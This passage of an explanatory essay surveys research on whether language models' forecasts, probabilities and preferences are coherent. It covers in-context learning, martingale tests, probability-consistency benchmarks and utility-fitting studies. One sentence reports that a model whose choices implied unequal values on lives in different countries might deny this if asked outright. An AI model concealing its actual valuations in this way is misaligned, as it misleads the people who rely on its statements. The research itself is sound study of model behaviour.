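Here N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much higher the generalising predictor's average training loss is than the memorising predictor's. ΔK is how much more complex the memorising predictor is, where a predictor's complexity is the compressed size of its code and data, raised to a power β. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted α, β and γ to the transformers' outputs.

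For example, with γ = 1, α = 0.5, ΔL = 0.02 and ΔK = 6, the weight on memorising is 0.12 after 40,000 steps, 0.5 after 90,000 and 0.88 after 160,000. Doubling ΔK moves the halfway point from 90,000 steps to 360,000. A larger set of tasks takes more bits to store and usually makes ΔL smaller, so the time before the network memorises grows faster than the number of tasks. If the two predictors become almost identical on the training tasks, memorising can take longer than any practical training run.

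The formula explained an average of 97 per cent of the variance in the regression outputs and agreed with the classification outputs 92 per cent of the time. It also worked for combinations of task number and training length that the researchers hadn't used for fitting. Without that test, the formula, with its three adjustable numbers, might only have described the outputs after the fact, as an arbitrary prior can. The complexity measure failed in three of the classification conditions, and the researchers repaired it by multiplying the size of the generalising predictor's code by five. Networks with a constant learning rate also stopped short of complete memorisation, contrary to the formula. Gradually lowering the learning rate helped, but only with the right settings.

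Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that above a threshold further training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues based this claim on the network's distance to ridge regression, though they had also measured its distance to the memorising predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues compared how the two distances changed. Suppose a network's distance to ridge regression falls from 0.10 to 0.08 during training, while its distance to the memorising predictor falls from 0.20 to 0.12. The network has moved closer to both, but faster towards the memorising predictor. They found this pattern in networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks, and they think the distance to ridge regression would eventually start to rise.

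Their claimed refutation is an extrapolation. Their regression runs lasted 100,000 steps, and in the cases they cite the networks were still approaching ridge regression at the end. Raventós and colleagues had trained small transformers for 2 million steps, with larger sets of tasks, and the threshold did not move. Neither group has shown what happens in much longer training.

Other studies also find that networks generalise before they memorise. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) attributes the networks' temporary use of ridge regression to a changing trade-off between loss and complexity. The paper checks this explanation by measuring the complexity of the fully trained networks, but notes that there is no general theory for choosing a complexity measure in deep learning.

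A preference for simplicity may not explain every such switch. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares the losses of four idealised Bayesian predictors on training sequences. As the number of tasks increases, the loss of one of the generalising predictors falls below that of one of the memorising predictors. A similar crossover occurs as the sequences get longer. If a network could use only these two predictors, the lower average loss would be enough to favour switching.

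The evidence so far best supports the argument from average performance in the limit of long training with a sufficiently large network. Before that limit, the prior that fits a network also depends on how long it has trained and how hard each rule is to learn. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more, which is consistent with this.

### Coin tosses in a prompt

Nobody can calculate the ideal predictor for a large language model's training text. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) therefore tests a property that many Bayesian predictors share, whatever their priors. The property applies to *exchangeable* data, which are equally probable in any order, like tosses of one coin.

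Someone who has seen three heads and has a uniform prior expects a fourth head with probability 0.8. Suppose he invents the fourth toss using his own probabilities instead of observing it. A head, which has probability 0.8, would raise his forecast for the next toss to 5/6, and a tail, which has probability 0.2, would lower it to 4/6. The probability-weighted average of these forecasts is again 0.8. Invented data contain no information, so they should not change his forecast on average. This is the *martingale property*. A forecaster who moved to 0.9 after an invented head and to 0.6 after an invented tail would violate this property, because his average would be 0.84.

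The property matters if a company uses a language model to complete an unfinished drug trial. With results from 50 of 100 patients, the company might have the model generate results for the other 50, then use the completed data to decide whether to continue. If the model's forecasts drift as it generates patients, the decision depends partly on the order in which they are generated.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several versions of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now old models. In the coin experiment, a model received 50 tosses and then repeatedly generated 25 or 100 more. With 25 generated tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, though GPT-4 often did not. With 100, more of them went outside it. In an experiment with normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed when the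 data described patients' symptoms and diagnoses in words. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also shrank more slowly with extra data than Bayesian uncertainty does.

The models would still fail the test under a different prior over the coin's bias, because two quite different priors gave almost identical ranges for the test after 50 observed tosses. Occasional errors might explain part of the drift, since a model that errs on 1 per cent of tosses has a 22 per cent chance of erring at least once within 25 tosses and a 63 per cent chance within 100. Falck and colleagues made their tests robust to such outliers for this reason.

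They conclude that the experiments falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. That is too strong if "Bayesian" means optimal for the training distribution, because the ideal predictor for some training distributions fails the test. Suppose every training sequence comes from a coin that someone replaces after the tenth toss. After three heads, the ideal forecast is 0.8 for the fourth toss and 0.5 for the eleventh, but the martingale property requires the two forecasts to be equal. The pattern in a written list of numbers often changes partway through, and a perfect predictor of documents would allow for this. The results rule out that the models predict as if the data came from a single fixed coin with a reasonable prior over its bias, but they don't rule out every prior over documents.

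The largest GPT-3 did better on the coin task than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that the two newer models may have done worse than GPT-3 because they were further trained to follow instructions. That would fit the argument from average performance, since such training replaces the text-prediction loss with a different target.

Transformers also violate exchangeability in a simpler way, by changing their forecasts when the same examples appear in a different order. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) counts this as a clear violation. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reply that it is a matter of degree, which log loss can measure. Suppose the ideal forecast is 0.8, but a model gives 0.75 for half the orderings and 0.85 for the rest. This adds only about 0.008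 nats to its average loss, compared with an unavoidable loss of 0.5 nats, so training exerts little pressure to remove the inconsistency.

Chlon and colleagues also compared models' forecasts with those of a non-Bayesian rule that uses the observed frequencies as probabilities, and so gives heads a probability of 100% after three heads in a row. The models' forecasts were closer to the Bayesian ones, especially when there were few examples. They also trained networks with different encodings and traced the order effect to the part of a transformer that represents each item's position. The network needs this part for ordinary text, where order matters, so the inconsistency may be a side effect of a useful feature.

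### Experiments that could separate the views

Longer training could settle the dispute about the threshold. Researchers could fit the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues to transformers trained on a few hundred regression tasks, use it to predict when a transformer trained on 4,096 tasks will begin to memorise, and then train well past that point. If the network's distance to ridge regression starts to rise near the predicted time, the network does eventually move towards the Bayes-optimal rule for its training tasks. If the distance keeps falling, something else must be keeping the network at a higher training loss.

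To test whether coherence extends beyond the training data, one could train networks on sequences of only five tosses and examine their forecasts after a hundred. Uniform biases and the three kinds of coin described earlier fit such training equally well but imply different forecasts for long records. It would therefore be more informative to check whether any single prior over coins fits all of a network's long-record forecasts than whether a particular prior does. Forecasts from such a prior would have to satisfy the martingale property and ignore the order of the tosses. A fit would mean that inductive bias had extended coherence to sequences longer than those on which training enforces it, while the lack of one would mean that the network was coherent only where incoherence raised its loss.

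When a language model fails the martingale test, it is hard to tell whether the failure is a mistake or reflects a reasonable prediction that the data will change. Researchers could separate the two by training a transformer from scratch on artificial documents of coin flips, some from a fixed coin and some from coins whose bias changes at known rates. They could then calculate how far the ideal predictor for those documents would fail the test. A network that failed by the same amount would be Bayesian for its documents, and any additional drift would be its own error.

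## Are the probabilities and preferences of language models coherent?

When researchers can't calculate the ideal answers to compare with a language model's, they can still check whether the model's answers are consistent with each other. The results are evidence about whether broad training pushes a system towards having a prior and a utility function even where no training task required them.

### Coherence tests that need no prior

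Most of the tests come from the laws of probability. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to one, and "rain and wind" can't be more probable than rain alone. For preferences, the usual test is transitivity, so a model that picks A over B and B over C should also pick A over C. A model should also give the same answer if someone rewords a question without changing its meaning.

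Incoherent probabilities are dominated if every one of them counts towards the loss. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5, and her loss is the sum of the squared errors on both. Her loss is 0.41 if it rains and 0.61 if it doesn't. Announcing 0.55 and 0.45 would lower it by 0.005 in either case, so training on both questions would favour the coherent pair, but only slightly. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) cites a general theorem of this kind, that for any incoherent set of probabilities some coherent set is closer to the truth.

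Violations can be much larger. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave models a table of 300 batteries from an older and a newer production line. Slow charging had preserved the capacity of 110 out of 139 older-line batteries and 22 out of 57 newer-line ones. One question was how likely a battery picked at random from all 300 would be to keep its capacity if somebody charged it slowly, whichever line it came from. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 0.6735. In separate conversations, it correctly gave the two lines' shares of the batteries as 0.54 and 0.46, and their success rates with slow charging as 0.791 and 0.386. Together these answers imply

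0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386 ≈ 0.605

A bookmaker who could trade with the model at all of these prices would be certain to make nearly 7 pence on every £1 ticket. The mismatch alone is not enough to tell which answer is wrong, but the table shows that it is DeepSeek's 0.6735. That figure is the success rate among the batteries that really were charged slowly, 132 out of 196. The older line supplied 71 per cent of those batteries but only 54 per cent of the whole set.

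Choices need a slightly different test, because a model may choose differently each time. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether seven moral principles can be ranked so that, in every pair, the model chooses the higher-ranked one with a probability of at least 0.5, or 0.9 in a stricter version. Seven principles form 21 pairs, so there are 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, possible patterns of majority choices. Only 5,040 of these come from a ranking, so transitivity excludes 99.8 per cent of the patterns, but it allows every ranking, including exact opposites.

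### Probabilities, from 2024 to 2026

Zhu and Griffiths tested two GPT models and two sizes of Llama 2, all now old, on 24 pairs of events. Half of the pairs concerned the weather in England on a random day in 2025, and the rest concerned political and social changes. They combined each model's answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

The results resembled those of earlier experiments on people. Sums with equal numbers of positive and negative terms averaged close to zero, and the others averaged further above zero the more their positive terms outnumbered their negative ones. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

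A model that always answered 0.5 would produce a similar pattern. Zhu and Griffiths favour a less extreme explanation, in which a person or model simulates a few samples of the event and combines them with a prior centred on one half. With ten samples and a uniform prior, probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 produce average estimates of 0.333, 0.25 and 0.5, so the sum above is 0.083 instead of zero. The answers are incoherent together even though each is a Bayesian estimate. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data don't distinguish this explanation from one in which noise corrupts the samples.

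The newest results are better. Potash tested seven models from 2026 with 1,590 prompts each. In a typical item, several newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt lists how often each paper's past reports were correct. A paper can be careful or careless, but the prompt doesn't reveal which. Potash asked for the probability that the plant will close, then separately for the probability that one paper is careful, and for the probability of closure if it is and if it isn't. In one item the correct answers are 0.258 for a careful paper, 0.114 for closure if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the probability of closure should be

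0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash measured the gap between a model's direct answer to a question and the answer implied by its answers to the question's parts. The gap is in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. Near one half, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. For some items, Potash also asked every question in three wordings. A gap that stays at about 0.3 whatever the wording shows that the model's judgments are inconsistent, while a gap that changes sign between wordings shows only that its answers are unstable.

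| Model | Average gap | Scatter from rewording | Persistent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

The last column is a root-mean-square average, so a few large gaps can raise it a lot. DeepSeek was almost exact on most items and far off on a few. The estimates are also rough, since they rest on 57 items. For example, the interval for Opus runs from 0 to 0.14, so Opus may be no more coherent than GPT.

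The direct answers of the two best models differed from their own implied answers by less than 2 percentage points on average. All seven models also passed the simplest tests, and the probabilities they gave to a set of alternatives typically added up to within 0.02 of one. Someone who checked only claims and their negations would have found almost nothing wrong with any of the models.

Part of this coherence is just correct arithmetic. When a newspaper or fault-diagnosis item stated every probability, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. A model that calculates both sides of an equation correctly will be coherent, so these items don't show that it has settled on a prior of its own. Items with phrases such as "most sources are careful" are more informative, because the model has to supply the numbers. In the hardest of these, a claim was true only if several smaller claims were all true.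 The average gap on those items was 0.16 for GPT and 0.23 for Opus, but 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

Longer reasoning didn't make the models more coherent. GPT and Opus used about 400 and 500 tokens (fragments of text) of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. When different wordings of the same question changed how long a model reasoned, its coherence didn't measurably change. Large gaps were a useful warning of mistakes, because in every model, direct answers with a gap above 0.5 were at least twice as far from the truth as those with a gap of 0.1 or less.

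### Choosing between a kayak and a carbon tax

Preferences are harder to explain if training only enforces performance, because no ordinary task rewards a model for ranking a kayak against a carbon tax. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of such outcomes, drawn from a set of 500. They usually repeated each prompt ten times, and they swapped the order of the options.

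They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because the models' choices varied, each utility was a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y was

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models.

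The larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1 per cent of triples. Their utilities for lotteries were closer to the expected utility of the outcomes. When they answered questions in their own words, they named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

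A coherent utility function can still be very strange. GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues add that the model might deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked outright. The utility function would then describe the model's choices in one format but not its statements in another.

Critics have questioned how much the cycle rate shows. A model that always picked the option whose name comes first in the alphabet would never produce a cycle, whatever the outcomes were. But Mazeika and colleagues varied the language, syntax, framing and option labels for two GPT models and found that the utilities stayed similar, which makes such a superficial rule unlikely for those models.

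The treatment of order effects matters more. Some models often pick option A (or B) regardless of its content. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders, which turns this pattern into a 50–50 choice, and they interpret the pattern as a way of expressing indifference. They support this by showing that averaging makes the fitted utilities more accurate. But averaging would also help if the pattern were a plain bias that distorted weak preferences. A model that always picked A would have cycles in a quarter of its triples if each pair were presented once in a random order, but with averaging it would be perfectly coherent and indifferent between all options.

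*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) counts cycles caused by the order of the options as real incoherence. In its experiments, 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose, such as answering one of two questions from Quora. More capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. When models with strong position biases were removed, this correlation weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation fell to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. For a set of professional tasks, the correlation was only −0.25 and could easily be due to chance. More capable models may therefore have fewer cycles partly because they are less influenced by which option comes first.

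*Incoherent Values?* (2026) criticizes tests that use only pairs of options. It places outcomes on ladders with seven levels and checks whether a model's preference changes steadily from one end to the other. On average, a steadily rising or falling curve explained 93 per cent of the variation in the models' choices, but strict order held in only 59.5 per cent of cases. The second figure may overstate the disorder. If one error in the six comparisons between neighbouring levels is enough for a ladder to fail, a model that gets each comparison right 92 per cent of the time would fail on about 40 per cent of ladders. Even so, models can look orderly in pairwise tests while many of their finer comparisons are inconsistent.

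Adding options to a menu can also make models' preferences incoherent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested models on choices between portfolios. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 to 1.000, but the models violated the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires that the preference between two options stay the same when another is added. Someone with a fixed utility for each portfolio would meet this requirement. The evidence therefore supports the claim that recent models rank pairs of options fairly consistently, but not yet the claim that a single utility function explains all their choices.

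### Mistakes that vary and mistakes that repeat

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, report that models become more incoherent the longer they reason, which seems to conflict with the studies above. But they use the word for a different property. They give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

The bias is the error of the model's average answer, and the variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error.

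A forecaster who always gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.5 has no variance, so her error-incoherence is zero although her probabilities are incoherent. The measure can also rise as a model improves. Suppose an old model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a new one has 0.01 and 0.04. The new model has an eighth of the error and less variance, but its error-incoherence is 80 per cent, up from 25 per cent.

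Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. In most cases they collected at least 30 answers per question. Variance made up more of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer. They acknowledge that these questions were also harder, so they split the answers to each science question at the median reasoning length. Variance made up more of the error in the longer answers, although these were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

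This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes scattered mistakes, because a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Models may reason for longer on attempts that have already gone wrong.

As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the data for the hardest questions were noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced the bias faster than the variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it steadily. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong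 goal.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the forum user RobertM objects that a model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth would count as extremely incoherent, though its tiny errors are no evidence that it lacks a goal of its own. By the same measure, a rock would count as extremely coherent. In the comments, someone writing as one of the paper's authors accepted that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion.

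Averaging independent answers reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. If the new model above averaged 16 answers, its variance would fall from 0.04 to 0.0025, but its squared bias would stay at 0.01. In Potash's test, averaging over wordings should remove most of GLM's gap but much less of Gemini's, although both have the same average gap.

### Why might a model be coherent?

Training may have removed incoherence because it made models perform worse on the training tasks. Accurate probabilities are coherent, so training on mathematics or forecasting can produce coherence without testing for it. This fits the finding that current models pass simple probability tests. It fits the preferences less well, since training doesn't penalize a preference cycle involving a kayak. Wang and colleagues also found that models avoid tedious tasks and prefer questions that invite abstract reflection,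 and they argue that training objectives don't easily explain these preferences. This explanation covers such cases only if consistency learned on rewarded tasks spreads to choices that were never rewarded.

Models may instead learn coherence from their training text. People mostly agree that a child's life matters more than a kayak, and a network that predicts their writing will learn the same ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities, and they suspect this is because the models' training text overlaps. They also had a model answer as various politicians. Its utilities when answering as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those it gave as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and 0.13 with those it gave as Donald Trump. If one network can produce many different utility functions, its usual one may belong to the character it normally plays. But Wang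 and colleagues note that Buchanan and Foster found large differences in how strongly models avoid risk, which shared text alone wouldn't predict.

A model can copy coherent people and still be incoherent. Suppose a third of authors rank three drinks, from best to worst, as tea, coffee, cocoa; a third rank them coffee, cocoa, tea; and a third rank them cocoa, tea, coffee. Then two thirds prefer tea to coffee, two thirds prefer coffee to cocoa, and two thirds prefer cocoa to tea. A model that gave the most common answer about each pair would have circular preferences, even though no author does.

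Something similar can happen with probabilities. Suppose Ann thinks a newspaper is careful with probability 0.9, and that a plant will close with probability 0.9 if the paper is careful and 0.1 if it isn't. Bob thinks the paper is careful with probability 0.1 and gives closure a probability of 0.1 in both cases. Their probabilities of closure are 0.82 and 0.10, which average 0.46. But if a model also averages their other answers, it gives 0.5 for a careful paper, 0.5 for closure if the paper is careful and 0.1 if it isn't, which together imply a 0.30 probability of closure. The model's probabilities for a claim and its negation would always sum to 1, but its probability of closure wouldn't match the one implied by its answers about the newspaper. Potash found this pattern in several models but didn't investigate whether averaging over authors caused it.

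Developers can also train for consistency directly. The research organisation LawZero proposes a system called Scientist AI, whose training penalises inconsistent probabilities for possible explanations of the data. Potash assumes that the seven commercial models had no such training, though their developers don't publish enough detail to rule out other consistency training. Qiu, Sha and colleagues trained language models to imitate a Bayesian reasoner and tested them on new tasks, in a study that *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites. They conclude that this training enables probabilistic reasoning. Coherence taught on some tasks may carry over to others, but ordinary training doesn't necessarily teach it.

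Preferences respond to direct training too. Mazeika and colleagues briefly trained a small Llama model on 10,196 choices made by a simulated assembly of American citizens. This replaced much of the model's preference ranking, and its agreement with the assembly on other pairs of options rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. But the model became slightly less likely to act on its ranking, naming its highest-utility option on 30.0 per cent of open-ended questions, down from 36.6 per cent.

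### An experiment with invented goods

An easy first step would be to run the same tests on one model at each stage of its training. If cycles were already rare after text prediction, before any training on rewards, imitation would best explain most of the coherence. Wang and colleagues didn't have access to models at that stage and say they can't tell where the preferences came from.

Researchers would have to control the training text as well as the tasks to separate the explanations properly. They could train small language models from scratch on artificial writing about 40 invented goods. Half of the models would learn from text whose authors all rank the goods the same way. The other half would learn from text whose authors disagree, like the drinkers of tea, coffee and cocoa, so that the most common preferences form cycles.

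Each group would then split into three matched sets, with the same amount of further training on 20 of the goods:

- One set would trade the goods for points. Every swap would cost a small fee and the final good would have a fixed value, so a model that traded in circles would lose points.
- Another would see the same offers, but its score would depend only on spelling the goods' names correctly.
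- The last would lose points whenever its choices formed a cycle, whichever goods it preferred.

The important test would use the 20 goods that appeared only in the text. If coherence comes from imitation, cycles among these goods should be rare after consistent text and common after conflicting text, regardless of further training. If removing costly behaviour produces general coherence, the models that traded should have fewer cycles than those that practised spelling, even after conflicting text. If coherence requires direct training, only the penalty for cycles should reduce them in this way.

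More than one of these effects could appear, and the design would measure the size of each. Trading might also remove cycles among the traded goods and leave other cycles unchanged, in which case training would have enforced coherence only where incoherence lost the model points.
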